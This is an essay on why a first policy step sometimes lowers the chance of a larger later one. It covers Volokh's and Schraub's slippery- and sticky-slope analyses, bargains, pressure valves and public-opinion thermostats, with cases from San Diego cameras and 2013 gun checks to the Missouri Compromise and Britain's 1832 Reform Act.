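# When a first policy step reduces pressure for the next: compromise, partial satisfaction, fixed lines and backlash

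## How a first step can make the next one less likely

A slippery slope argument opposes a modest change on the ground that it will make a larger, less welcome change more likely later. James Madison used one in 1785, in his *Memorial and Remonstrance Against Religious Assessments*, and campaigners still use them against gun registers, speech restrictions and police cameras. But sometimes the modest change makes the larger one less likely, which gives people who fear the larger change a reason to support the modest one.

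San Diego's streetlights are a useful example for defining the terms. Around 2016 the city began installing cameras on its streetlights as part of a switch to LED bulbs. The system was meant to count people walking, cycling or driving through busy intersections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego police ramp up use of streetlamp cameras to crack cases* (2019). In 2018 police began using the footage to solve crimes. Protests followed, and in September 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras turned off until the city had rules for them (Wray, 2023). The city council later voted to let police use cameras and license plate readers on 500 streetlights, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023).

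The starting position, 0, is no cameras. The first step, A, is a network that counts traffic, and the next step, B, is a network that the police use for surveillance. In 2016, a San Diego resident who liked A and disliked B had to decide whether A was worth the risk of B. If A made B more likely, the city was on a slippery slope. If A made B less likely, there was a stabilizing mechanism, which here means any process by which a first step makes the next one less likely.

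### Voters with one favorite point

More than a decade before San Diego's cameras, the law professor Eugene Volokh analyzed an almost identical hypothetical case in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). In it, a city could have street cameras whose tapes the police recycle every day (A), or the same cameras with permanent archives and face recognition (B). Volokh first assumes conditions under which nobody has much to fear from A. Voters are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics, and have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one favorite point on the line from 0 (no cameras) to B and likes the other options less the further they are from it.

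Suppose that 30 percent of these voters want no cameras, 40 percent want A and 30 percent want B. The moderates who want A join the supporters of B to move from 0 to A. When someone then proposes B, the moderates join the opponents of all cameras to defeat it. Adopting A has not made B any more or less popular.

Volokh thinks this is a sensible first approximation, but that real politics departs from it in ways that produce slippery slopes. Busy people ignore changes that look small. They take the existence of a law as evidence that the law is a good idea, or they find B moderate once A has become normal. Legislators read a movement's recent win as a sign that it will win again, an inference known as political momentum. Some voters have two-peaked preferences, meaning that they like A less than either doing nothing or going on to B. For example, they think cameras cost too much, but if the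 city has already paid for them, they would rather get full use out of them.

The left-hand column below shows Volokh's example of what those voters can do. He assumes that a change in the law needs 55 percent support, because legislatures have built-in obstacles to change. The right-hand column varies his example by moving 18 percent of the voters from one ranking to another and leaving the other voters' rankings unchanged.

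| | Volokh's example | Variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank 0, then A, then B | 26% | 26% |
| Rank 0, then B, then A | 18% | none |
| Rank A, then 0, then B | 14% | 14% |
| Rank A, then B, then 0 | none | 18% |
| Rank B, then A, then 0 | 42% | 42% |
| Vote to move from 0 straight to B | 42%, fails | 60%, passes |
| Vote to move from 0 to A | 56%, passes | 74%, passes |
| Vote to move from A to B | 60%, passes | 42%, fails |

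In Volokh's example, B cannot beat 0 but can win once A is in place, so the 14 percent who wanted A and nothing more have helped bring about the result they like least. In the variation, B would have beaten 0 in a straight vote but loses once A is in place, because 18 percent of the voters would have accepted B to get some cameras, and A already gives them some. Every voter in the variation is single-peaked, so A can block B under the same kind of preferences that make slippery slopes unlikely, provided that B would have come to a vote if A had failed.

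Volokh acknowledges this effect only briefly. In a footnote to a parallel example about banning marijuana, he concedes that A turns a tenth of the voters against B, but adds that a larger group moves toward B and outweighs them. Which group is larger depends on the particular electorate and can't be determined from the model.

### The sticky slope

Schraub (2013) named the reverse case in *Sticky Slopes*, an article about American social movements. A sticky slope exists when a movement's victory on A makes its victory on B harder. Schraub observes that the literature on slippery slopes had "by and large" ignored this possibility, which seems fair. Volokh's article is more than a hundred pages long but discusses it only in a parenthesis and a few notes. He grants that gun registration might energize gun-rights groups, or might work so badly that voters who favored gun control lose faith in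 it.

Schraub opens with two court cases that have similar facts. California and Maryland had both passed laws against discrimination based on sexual orientation before their highest courts considered same-sex marriage. In 2008 the California court struck down the state's marriage ban, treating such laws as a sign that the state now regarded gay and lesbian people as equals. The Maryland court had upheld its state's ban a year earlier, citing the same kind of progress as evidence that gay and lesbian people were not politically powerless and so did not need special protection from the majority.

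A may not have caused the defeat of B in Maryland. Judges who would have upheld the ban anyway may have used A as a respectable reason for doing so, an argument Schraub calls a pretextual sticky slope. He also writes from the standpoint of a movement that wants B. People who fear B can ask the same question about whether A makes it less likely, but they would welcome a finding that it does, while the movement would be disappointed.

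### Comparing B after A with B without A

A is a slippery slope toward B if B is more likely after a legislature adopts A than it would have been if that legislature had refused A. If B is less likely, A is a stabilizing step. Neither has to settle whether B happens. Rizzo and Whitman stress in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that a slope makes the later decision more likely without making it highly likely, let alone inevitable. If B follows in 10 of 100 cases with A and would have followed in 5 without it, A is a slippery slope, even though 90 cases stopped at A.

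An invented example of the other kind involves 200 comparable disputes. In 100 of them the legislature adopts A, and B follows in 40. In the other 100 it refuses A, and B follows in 60. Adopting A cuts the chance of B by 20 percentage points, so A stabilizes, even though 40 legislatures go on from A to B.

An opponent of A could write an accurate book about those 40 cases. It would leave out the 60, because when a legislature goes straight from 0 to B, there is no first step to blame. Yet refusing A might lead to B. Volokh notes that voters may punish what looks like obstinacy, or that a public that thinks something must be done may get angry enough to demand the stronger measure.

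That example depends on the legislatures being comparable. In practice, legislatures tend to adopt A where many people want change, which is also where B is most likely to pass. Suppose that A has no effect on B's chances, and that B passes in 60 percent of places with strong demand and 20 percent of places with weak demand, with 100 places of each kind. If 80 of the strong-demand places and 20 of the weak-demand places adopt A, B will pass in 52 of the 100 places that adopted A and 28 of the 100 that didn't. The whole difference comes from which places adopted A, even though it looks as if adopting A made B more likely.

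A distortion in the other direction can make A look more stabilizing than it is. Rizzo and Whitman distinguish slippery slope arguments from slippery slope events, and point out that a persuasive argument can prevent the event. If people refuse A exactly where the slide to B looks most likely, the places that adopt A will be those where the slide was less likely to begin with.

Volokh would have liked to illustrate his article with histories of actual slippery slopes, but he mostly held back because it is so hard to tell whether a first step A caused a later step B or whether B would have happened anyway. Showing that A prevented B is just as hard, and perhaps harder, because B never happened.

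### Preventing B, delaying it, or doing nothing to it

Suppose a legislature adopts A and ten years later has still not adopted B. A may have prevented B. It may also have only delayed B, making it less likely within ten years but equally likely within thirty. Or B may be something the legislature would not have adopted even without A. The history alone is consistent with all three explanations, though supporters of A will be tempted to choose the one that most favors it.

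The San Diego case looks different depending on when it is assessed. The police lost their access to the city's cameras, but the cameras returned in December 2023, this time with plate readers, according to the City of San Diego's *Smart streetlight license plate reader helping solve crimes*. The shut-off lasted a little over three years, so someone who looked at the city in 2021 might have concluded that public protest had stopped the slide.

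During those years, the city passed an ordinance on surveillance technology and set up a privacy advisory board. The police returned to a system that stored video for at most 15 days and plate records for at most 30, according to Axios. The ordinance was meant to restrain surveillance, but it also made B easier to defend. Police representatives argued that with a policy in place it was common sense to resume, and the council majority agreed that the policy was working, although the board had advised against the program.

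Delay can still be worthwhile. Volokh cites the United States Constitution, whose supporters offered its checks and balances to people who feared that a small federal government would grow into a large one. The government did grow, and Volokh thinks that a strong federal government was probably inevitable. But he thinks the Constitution likely slowed that growth, and that in the meantime people who feared it could join coalitions for sensible measures because they trusted the checks to hold for a while.

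### The cost of fearing B

Some people would accept a first policy step, A, if they could be sure of stopping there. When they can't be sure, a worthwhile A may fail only because of what might come after it. Volokh calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency.

The American fight over background checks in 2013 comes close to it. The proposal from Senators Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey (A) would have extended checks on gun buyers to gun shows and online sales, with exemptions, as PolitiFact summarized it, for family and friends. The fear was a national register of gun owners and, eventually, confiscation (B). In Quinnipiac University's *Background Checks Could Lead to Gun Confiscation* (2013), a poll of 1,711 registered voters, 91 percent supported checks for all buyers. Asked whether the government would use the information to confiscate legally owned guns, 48 percent said that it would.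 The two figures overlap, so at least 39 percent of voters both wanted the checks and expected confiscation. (Some of them, as the pollster Peter Brown remarked, may have been hoping for it.)

Fear of a gun registry evidently did very little to reduce public support for A, but it seems to have mattered more in the Senate. The proposal got 54 votes, short of the 60 it needed, and Roll Call's *Senate torpedoes background check deal* (2013) reports that many opponents gave this fear as their reason. Senator Dean Heller said that the bill "could lead to the creation of a national gun registry" (quoted in The Nation's *Shame on the Senate*), and Senator Mike Johanns, in The Washington Times (2013), called it a first step toward one.

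The bill already contained a safeguard against B. In a speech in the Congressional Record, a supporter reminded colleagues that it banned a register outright and set a 15-year felony sentence for any official who stored the records. Existing federal law also prohibited a register. PolitiFact found that none of this reassured the gun-rights groups. Some opponents also had objections that even a perfect guarantee against B would not have answered. When Gallup asked people who were glad of the bill's defeat for their reasons, 19 percent said the measure wouldn't work and 11 percent said people, not guns, were the problem.

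Still, anyone who wants A and can do without B has an interest in making B less likely, since each swing voter who stops worrying about B might vote for A. This might happen in four main ways. A two-sided bargain, in which each side gains one change and concedes another, may settle the dispute without either side appearing to have won. A partial step may act as a pressure valve, satisfying so many of the people who wanted change that too few are left to push for B. A bright line, a limit so plain that everyone can see whether someone has crossed it, may hold at A, especially if its authors entrench it by making it harder to change than an ordinary rule. Finally, a visible step may provoke backlash, resistance that would not have arisen without it. Backlash can block B, but supporters of A can hardly plan for it, and it may defeat them too.

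## The view that a bargain can settle the dispute

A two-sided bargain might stop a slide from A to B because neither side appears to have won.

In May 1991 the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, which proposed a waiting period for handgun purchases, despite opposition from the National Rifle Association (NRA). Charles Schumer, then a congressman, declared that the NRA had lost its "stranglehold" on Congress. Volokh uses the episode to explain political momentum. Supporters of gun control expected the bill to help them win stricter controls, but it isn't obvious why, if most members of Congress opposed handgun registration the day before the vote, they would support it the day after.

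Volokh answers that legislators don't know how much defying the NRA would hurt them politically. Polls are of limited use because they don't show how strongly voters feel or what they will think after both sides have advertised. So legislators look at which side has been winning. A victory for gun control is some evidence that the NRA is weaker than it seemed, and a legislator who was voting with the NRA out of fear may reconsider. This can happen without any change in people's opinions of registration or in either side's actual strength.

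### What legislators infer from a win

Suppose legislators think there is a 50 percent chance that the gun-control movement is strong. A strong movement would win A 80 percent of the time, and a weak one 40 percent. In 100 such cases, the 50 strong movements would win 40 times and the 50 weak ones 20 times. Strong movements therefore account for 40 of the 60 wins, so a legislator who sees a win should raise the estimate from 50 to 67 percent. By the same reasoning, a legislator who sees A fail should lower the estimate to 25 percent.

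An ordinary compromise can still make a movement look stronger. A modest gun control that stops far short of a handgun ban still moves policy in one direction, and legislators can see who got it passed. Volokh's alternative is a two-sided bargain, such as a new gun control coupled with the relaxation of an existing one, which he thinks "should have no predictable effect" on anyone's estimate of either side's strength. In the example, if the bargain would pass 60 percent of the time whether the movement was strong or weak, its passage would leave the estimated chance that the movement is strong at 50 percent.

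| What legislators see | Chance if the movement is strong | Chance if it is weak | New estimate that it is strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passes alone | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| A fails | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| An even bargain passes | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| A lopsided bargain passes | 70% | 50% | 58% |

The last row shows how much depends on the terms. If gun-rights groups accepted a handgun register in exchange for slightly shorter waiting times, most legislators would conclude that those groups were in trouble. Even a balanced deal may not look balanced for long because, as Schraub observes, movements fight over what their earlier victories meant. Leaders on both sides have a reason to tell their members that their side won.

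Fighting over A is a gamble for people who fear B. In the example, they face a 60 percent chance that the estimate of the movement's chance of being strong will rise to 67 percent, and a 40 percent chance that it will fall to 25 percent. The average of those outcomes is 50 percent, which is where an even bargain would have left it. The bargain therefore removes the gamble without making the movement look weaker on average. That could matter a great deal. If wavering legislators would vote for B only once they thought the movement at least 60 percent likely to be strong, a fight over A would have a 60 percent chance of winning them over, and the bargain would have none.

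Compared with leaving guns off the agenda, though, the bargain doesn't change the estimated likelihood of B, because it only cancels the momentum that A would otherwise have created. To make B less likely than it was at the start, the bargain would also have to give B's supporters a reason to stop asking for it. Volokh doubts that they will stop on their own, because successful movements have paid staff, volunteers and donors, and tend to find a new proposal to back.

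How strong momentum is in practice is another matter, and the Brady Bill isn't a very good advertisement for it. In October 1991, five months after the House passed the bill, it voted 247 to 177 against adding a ban on 13 models of assault weapons to a crime bill. A gun-rights lobbyist said that his side "really had to win this one" to show that it still had clout, so he evidently believed in momentum, but the Brady vote hadn't given his opponents enough of it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Momentum Slippery Slopes*, a later version of the argument on his blog, Volokh allows that the effect seems not to have operated in this case. (Congress did pass an assault weapons ban in 1994, after the Brady Bill had become law, so the 1991 vote doesn't refute him either.)

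### Keeping the deal

The main objection to a bargain is that a later legislature can undo one half of it and keep the other. Suppose Congress passes a law that creates a gun register and relaxes the rules on carrying guns. Ten years later, a new majority restores the old carrying rules but keeps the register. Gun owners are then left with the one-sided A that they had refused. If they expect this, they will refuse the bargain too. Volokh asks whether such deals can be reliable without a constitution to protect them, but leaves the question open.

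He suggests that organized groups might manage what unorganized voters can't. Lobbies on both sides are always present in the legislature and have to keep dealing with each other, so a group that breaks a deal may lose the chance to make others. Whether this is enough depends on how long both sides expect the relationship to last. Say breaking the deal would be worth 10 to one group, and new deals would be worth 3 to it in each later session. If the relationship has a 90 percent chance of surviving from each session to the next, future deals are worth 27 in total, and the group should keep its word. If the chance is 50 percent, they are worth only 3, and it should break the deal.

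A group's leaders change, and they may be removed for making concessions. The arithmetic leaves this out because it treats the group as one person who remembers past deals. Volokh mentions that as the NRA lost members and political battles, its board replaced its leaders with people who took a harder line. A legislator who trusted the old leaders would have had to start again with the new ones.

The parties can also attach a payment that a side forfeits if it breaks the deal. Payments help to get deals made. In 1850 Congress offered Texas $10 million for its creditors if Texas gave up its claim to the populated parts of New Mexico, according to DeWitt and Schwartz in *Congress, Constituents, and Compromise in Antebellum America*. But once a side has received the money, the payment gives it no reason to keep its promise. A yearly subsidy that lapses when the recipient reopens the dispute would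 work better, although the legislature that pays it could also stop paying.

A more drastic reply is to hand over power instead of making a promise. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them, because they feared revolution and could not prevent it by offering money. The poor knew that the elites would have every reason to stop paying once the danger had passed. Once poorer voters were a majority, they could set the taxes themselves, even if they could no longer threaten a revolution.

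Invented numbers can illustrate the logic of their model. Suppose that the elite can transfer at most 10 a year to the poor, that people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, and that a revolution would be worth 60 to the poor in total. With the vote, the poor would collect 10 every year, which is worth 100. If the elite keeps power permanently, the poor get 10 now and 10 in each later year when they can threaten revolution. If they can do so in one year out of five, the elite's offer is worth 28, and they would do better to revolt. If they can do so in seven years out of ten, the offer is worth 73, and they would do better to accept.

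The better-organized poor are the ones who don't get the vote, because they can punish a broken promise almost at once and so don't need it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got a real democracy. The same reasoning supports Volokh's hope for organized lobbies, since a promise between groups is more believable when each will still be able to hurt the other later.

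The wider theory has some historical support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. However, University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* cites later research finding that states lacked the means to tax for redistribution before they extended the vote. If so, elites may never have been able to redistribute instead of extending the vote, as the model assumes they could.

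Acemoglu and Robinson also assume in their model that nobody can take the vote back. They argue that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties, but their own account of France includes a counterexample. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then passed restrictions in 1850 that took the vote away from 2.8 million men.

A transfer of power creates a bigger problem for people who fear B, because it protects A from reversal by strengthening the people most likely to want B. The poor can trust the elite's concession because their votes let them enforce it, but they can also use those votes to get more. Volokh lists such changes among the causes of slippery slopes, separately from momentum, because they alter a group's real power as well as its reputation. Both sides can trust a bargain only if each has some means of defending its half.

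Some deals may have settled a dispute. The political scientist Barry Weingast and his coauthors credit the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 with ending a century of violence between American workers and employers. They argue that it succeeded because it finally let labor, business and government make promises that the others could believe. An earlier American settlement and an earlier British one show how such promises can fail.

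### The Missouri line, 1820 to 1854

In 1819 and 1820 Congress was divided over slavery in the Louisiana Purchase, the vast territory that the United States had bought from France. The Missouri Compromise gave something to each side. Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one, and it banned slavery in the rest of the purchase north of latitude 36°30′. (Enslaved people, who had the most at stake, had no say in it.)

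The two sides never really agreed to this bargain, though it looks like the kind that Volokh recommends. The House of Representatives rejected the Senate's package, and Henry Clay, the Speaker, then got its contents through by dividing them into separate votes. As DeWitt and Schwartz show, only 53 members voted both to allow slavery in Missouri and to ban it north of the line. The other 126 voted for one of these and against the other. Each measure passed because the 53 voted with the side that wanted it.

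So most northerners and southerners could tell voters that they had conceded nothing. Voters punished many of the members who had conceded something. In the North, 25 percent of the compromisers won re-election, compared with 43 percent of those who voted against slavery in Missouri. In the South, two-fifths of the members who supported the line kept their seats, compared with two-thirds of those who opposed it. Northerners read the ban as permanent, while southern senators thought it would lapse in each territory that became a state. In an April 1820 letter to John Holmes, Jefferson called the outcome "a reprieve only, not a final sentence."

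The reprieve lasted 34 years, even though so few people had supported the deal. It lasted partly because the South gave up very little for much of that time. Lincoln said in *Speech on the Repeal of the Missouri Compromise (Peoria Address)* that the land north of the line stayed "a wilderness" for years. Arkansas, south of the line, entered the Union as a slave state. But the ban held when settlers arrived in Iowa, which became a free state, and in Minnesota, which Congress organized as a territory without lifting the ban.

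Weingast (2002), in *American Civil War Project*, gives more credit to an informal rule that Congress followed until 1850. Congress admitted free and slave states in pairs to keep the number of senators from each section equal, so each section could veto national laws it disliked. On this view, southerners could live with the line because they didn't have to trust the North to leave slavery alone elsewhere. Northerners who wanted to attack slavery knew the Senate would stop them, and most didn't try.

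Then the conditions that supported the arrangement changed. From the mid-1840s mass immigration made the North grow faster than the South. The price of slaves rose with the cotton economy, and Weingast argues that slavery stopped being profitable in the West, leaving the South few places to create new slave states. In 1850 Congress admitted California as a free state with no slave state to match it. The South kept its veto for a time because California and later Oregon sent senators who sympathized with it, but it could no longer count on keeping that veto.

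In 1854 Stephen Douglas, a Democratic senator from Illinois, introduced a bill to let settlers in Kansas and Nebraska decide about slavery for themselves. Both territories lay north of the Missouri Compromise line. Southern senators insisted on more, so he added a clause declaring the compromise "inoperative and void." The South broke the deal as its position was declining, which fits the logic of repeated bargaining, since a side that expects to have less influence in future has less to lose by breaking its word now.

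Lincoln compared the repeal of the Missouri Compromise to two starving men who divide a loaf, one of whom swallows his half and then grabs the other's. The original terms had left the North's share less secure than the South's. Congress couldn't take statehood back from Missouri or Arkansas, but it could repeal the ban on slavery that the North had received by an ordinary vote.

The compromise probably delayed the spread of slavery into the northern part of the purchase, since the ban was in force while Iowa and Minnesota were being settled. It's harder to argue that it settled the dispute, because Congress had to negotiate another settlement in 1850, which it again passed in separate parts. President Fillmore called that settlement "final and irrevocable," but Congress repealed the Missouri line four years later.

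### The Reform Act, 1832 to 1867

The British Reform Act of 1832 was closer to a large halfway move than to a two-sided bargain. It extended the vote to much of the middle class, and in return people who feared democracy were to get an end to the matter. Earl Grey, the prime minister, told Parliament that nobody opposed universal suffrage more than he did, and that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The Act brought the electorate to 813,000, as Acemoglu and Robinson report, and left the other 23 million people in Britain without a vote.

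Lord John Russell, who had brought the bill forward, explained the strategy to the House of Commons in November 1837, after Thomas Wakley, a radical member, had proposed a wider suffrage, a secret ballot and more frequent elections. He said that Grey and his colleagues had thought a large reform safer than a small one, because a large one might have "a prospect of being a final measure." Russell admitted that there had been corruption and intimidation at the recent elections, and was willing to improve the registration of voters. But he refused to reopen the main questions after only five years, because he thought that would be a breach of faith with the people he had worked with to pass the Act.

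This speech earned him the nickname "Finality Jack," which is a little unfair. In it he asked whether the Act was final in all respects and answered, "I say no such nonsense." He said the people of England were entitled to reconsider it and, if they wanted to, could replace him with someone who agreed with them. He was making a promise about his own conduct and knew he couldn't make one for later parliaments.

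In the end he didn't keep it himself. In February 1852, according to a contemporary news report on Dickens Journals Online, he asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill to extend the vote. He made several attempts during the 1850s, arguing that giving the vote to the upper levels of the working class would prevent a revival of radicalism. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the historian Lee's explanation that these attempts failed because the Commons "saw no need" for reform at this stage. The settlement's chief defender had by then abandoned it, but it stayed in place because the Commons didn't feel threatened.

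That changed in the 1860s. Campaigners founded the National Reform Union in 1864 and the Reform League in 1865, a sharp economic downturn caused widespread hardship, and riots broke out in London's Hyde Park in July 1866. Parliament passed the second Reform Act in 1867, 35 years after the first. It increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. Parliament extended the vote again in 1884, doubling the electorate.

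Acemoglu and Robinson's model helps to explain why the 1832 settlement was open to this challenge. In the model, extending the vote to some of the poor does not guarantee future redistribution unless the poor become a majority of voters, because otherwise the elite can still outvote them. The Act of 1832 gave middle-class voters some power to defend their gains, but most workers had gained nothing. Workers had also promised nothing in return, so they broke no agreement when many of them joined the Chartists, a mass movement for political rights, during the 1830s and 1840s.

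Fear of disorder may not fully explain the 1867 reform. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge a rival theory in which factions within the elite extended the vote to win new supporters. On that theory too, politicians treated the earlier reform as final only until they had something to gain by reopening the question.

The Act of 1832 may have made the Act of 1867 less likely. If Grey was right that refusing reform risked revolution, the first Act may have prevented something far more drastic, and without it Britain might have had a wide franchise decades earlier. But the first Act may instead have made the second more likely, even if reform doesn't raise expectations. Parliament had given way after riots, which gave people in 1866 a major piece of evidence that it would give way to pressure again. Volokh's legislators draw the same inference from a movement's last win.

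## The view that a partial step relieves pressure

Earl Grey wanted a large reform in 1832 partly because he feared what people might do if Parliament refused one. Volokh similarly concedes on The Volokh Conspiracy that voters angered by the rejection of a modest gun control might demand a total ban.

Even if refusing A would make nobody angry, adopting it may still reduce pressure for the next step. A doesn't have to solve the problem people were worried about, as long as enough of them think it does, or think the government has now done its share.

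Volokh notes that a refusal may also discredit a movement's leaders and let more radical or more moderate people take over. If the leaders asked for a modest A and lost, colleagues who always wanted to ask for B have an obvious argument against them. But Volokh warns that these effects are hard to predict, especially for outsiders, and a movement that has just lost on A may decide to ask for less.

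### Exhaustion and excuses

Two of Schraub's sticky slopes are psychological. In an exhaustion sticky slope, A uses up the political will that B would need. Legislators and citizens feel that they have given one group enough attention and turn to other concerns. Schraub thinks minority groups face the greatest risk, because they can't win without rousing a majority that has much else to think about. He adds that judges who were sympathetic at first may grow skeptical as years pass and nothing seems to change, so that the cause turns from "a moral imperative to an unwelcome chore."

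The judges in this example are tired because A achieved so little, whereas the legislators stopped paying attention because they thought A was enough. The judges' exhaustion is therefore a less reliable obstacle to B than the legislators' inattention. If A visibly fails, supporters of B can cite the failure as proof that something stronger is needed, and an angry public may well agree.

In an aversive sticky slope, past support for A serves as an excuse for opposing B. Schraub takes the idea from research on aversive racism, in which people who consider their own prejudices wrong look for neutral reasons to act on them. He cites a 1981 experiment in which white participants were considerably less likely to help a black person than a white person if they had a non-racist reason for refusing. Similarly, a legislator who once voted for an anti-discrimination law can point to that vote when opposing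 the next one. Here A lowers the chance of B only if the legislator would have been too ashamed to oppose B without the excuse.

The 2008 presidential election may have had a similar effect. Psychologists questioned a group of Americans before and after Barack Obama's victory. Afterward, the participants saw racism as less of a problem and expressed less support for policies to address racial inequality. But an election is not a policy step, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

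Some environmental groups expected the same thing to happen with climate policy. In June 2009 the House of Representatives was considering the Waxman-Markley bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Schraub quotes an email in which TheClean.org, a renewable energy coalition that opposed the bill, predicted that President Obama would sign it with great fanfare and asked whether the public would then think "that the problem is solved." If so, it would be hard to mobilize anyone for the stronger measures the coalition thought necessary.

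Nobody found out whether the coalition was right about what A would do to public demand, because the House narrowly passed the bill but the Senate never voted on it. The failure of A did not clear the way for B either. Congress passed no stronger cap in the following decade, which shows that a movement that refuses a partial step may end up with nothing.

The effect of a win on a movement's own supporters is also uncertain. Schraub reports that a win may satisfy the more moderate members, whose attention then drifts elsewhere, or lead donors to think the group no longer needs their help. But it may also attract people who like to back an effective organization. He cites a study of the American movement against the death penalty, which found a curved relationship between political success and the flow of support in and out of organizations, so a small win and a large one may have opposite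 effects.

### Three voters and an agenda

The pressure valve can work without any psychology, provided that some people like A better than B and like B better than nothing. Here is an invented legislature of three, with the value that each member attaches to each option:

| | 0 | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reformer | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Moderate | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Opponent | 0 | −1 | −3 |

In a vote between 0 and B, the reformer and the moderate both vote for B, which passes by two to one. If A is already in place, the moderate prefers it to B and votes with the opponent, so B fails by two to one. The moderate is like the 18 percent of voters in the variation on Volokh's camera example who would have accepted B to get some cameras.

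This depends on who controls the agenda. A beats both 0 and B by two to one, so if any member could propose any option at any time, the legislature would settle on A whatever it tried first. Adopting A makes a difference only if the legislature would otherwise vote only between 0 and B, perhaps because a committee chair who wants B decides which bills reach the floor. Adopting A matters more if B would be hard to reverse, since otherwise the moderate and the opponent could later replace B with A.

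The reformer has a reason to vote against A, because A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 3. The opponent dislikes A. If they both vote against it, A fails, B then goes to a vote against 0 and passes, and the opponent gets the result he likes least. He would have done better to vote for A. Volokh warns gun owners about this mistake in his concession.

In practice, neither the reformer nor the opponent knows whether B will come to a vote if A fails. The opponent loses 1 if A passes, and 3 if A fails and B comes to a vote, so he should support A if he thinks the chance of that vote is more than one in three. The reformer should oppose A under the same condition, though the two thresholds match only because of the numbers in the table. If they agree about the chance, one of them will join the moderate and A will pass. A fails only if the reformer thinks the chance is better than one in three and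 the opponent thinks it isn't. Environmentalists and industry groups that fought Waxman-Markley could each have been acting sensibly given their own forecasts, but at least one side's forecast must have been poor.

Levy (1997) developed a full economic model of this kind in *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements*. In his model, A is a trade deal between two countries and B is free trade among many. The bilateral deal may give important groups within a country such large gains that wider free trade would leave them worse off than the deal. Like the moderate, who gets 4 from A and only 2 from B, these groups then block the wider agreement. Levy finds that this is most likely when the two countries have similar supplies of labor, capital and other resources.

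Levy also concludes that bilateral deals can never increase political support for general free trade. In the simplest case, a single group decides every vote. Suppose this group prefers 0 to B. If it accepts A, it must like A at least as much as 0, and therefore more than B. So accepting A first can't make B pass if B would otherwise have failed, but it can make B fail when B would otherwise have passed.

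That conclusion doesn't apply to every legislature. In Volokh's example of two-peaked voters, passing A did allow B to pass when it otherwise would have failed, because one coalition voted for A and a different one voted to move from A to B. Not all trade models support Levy's result either. In a later model, if countries have equal endowments, global free trade is the only stable outcome whether or not they are free to sign bilateral deals. Levy expects the most trouble among similar countries, so the answer depends heavily on how the modeler describes trade and politics.

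### Public opinion as a thermostat

In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed a simpler reason why a partial step might weaken demand for more. A thermostat turns on the heat only while a room is colder than the set temperature. Wlezien suggested that the public responds to policy in a similar way, so its demand for more of a policy equals the level it prefers minus the level it already has.

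Suppose the public wants spending of 100 on some program and the government spends 80. If the first step, A, raises spending to 95, the gap shrinks from 20 to 5, although nobody's opinion about the right level has changed. Suppose the next step, B, would raise spending to 120. Before A, a voter who wants 100 would have been indifferent between 80 and 120, which are equally far from 100, but after A that voter would rather stay at 95.

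If B would raise spending to exactly 100, the public still wants B after A, but less urgently. A thermostat therefore protects people who fear that policy will overshoot what the public wants, but it does much less for people who think the public already wants too much, who have to hope that a gap of 5 is too small for anyone to campaign about.

A first step can also create a slippery slope if it raises the level of spending that the public prefers. If A raises spending from 80 to 95 but also raises the preferred level from 100 to 130, the gap between them grows from 20 to 35. This can happen when people come to like a policy after trying it. Montfort et al. (2023) found that Swiss voters who thought earlier climate policies had benefited them were more willing to support higher carbon prices.

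Wlezien tested his idea using American budgets and surveys that asked people whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. When spending on defense and social programs rose, support for further increases tended to fall. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found similar reactions in Britain and Canada. The reactions were weaker where several levels of government shared responsibility for a policy, presumably because voters found it harder to tell what each had done.

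The pattern does not hold on every issue. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, 2021) found it on issues where the two American parties regularly disagree, such as the size of government. On questions of cultural change, including equality for women and for gay people, opinion moved in one direction for decades, whichever party held power. Many of Schraub's examples of sticky slopes come from minority rights, where public opinion is least likely to behave like a thermostat. Sticky slopes there probably have some other cause, such as a court's doctrine or an organized opposition.

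These studies also can't show why demand fell. People may want less of a policy because they are satisfied with what they got or because they resent it, and both groups give the same answer when a survey asks whether there is "too much" or "too little" of it.

### Energy saving in Japan

Experiments can give better evidence of cause. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan suspended operations at most of its reactors, and a campaign known as *setsuden*, or power saving, urged people to use less air conditioning, unplug appliances and turn off lights. About four years later Seth Werfel, then a graduate student in political science at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan. He gave half of them a checklist to mark the energy-saving actions they had taken during the campaign, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger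 Actions*. The other half read a description of the campaign without a checklist, or read nothing about it. He then asked everyone whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

Kubota (2017), in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*, reports that people who received the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support the tax. (Kubota doesn't specify whether this means 13 percentage points or 13 percent of the original level, which would be a smaller fall.) They also tended to rate individual action as more important than government action, and to think that energy and the environment shouldn't be a top national priority. Support fell among people of all political ideologies. It fell most among those who had completed the most actions and those who cared most about the environment, who would otherwise have been the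 most likely to support the tax.

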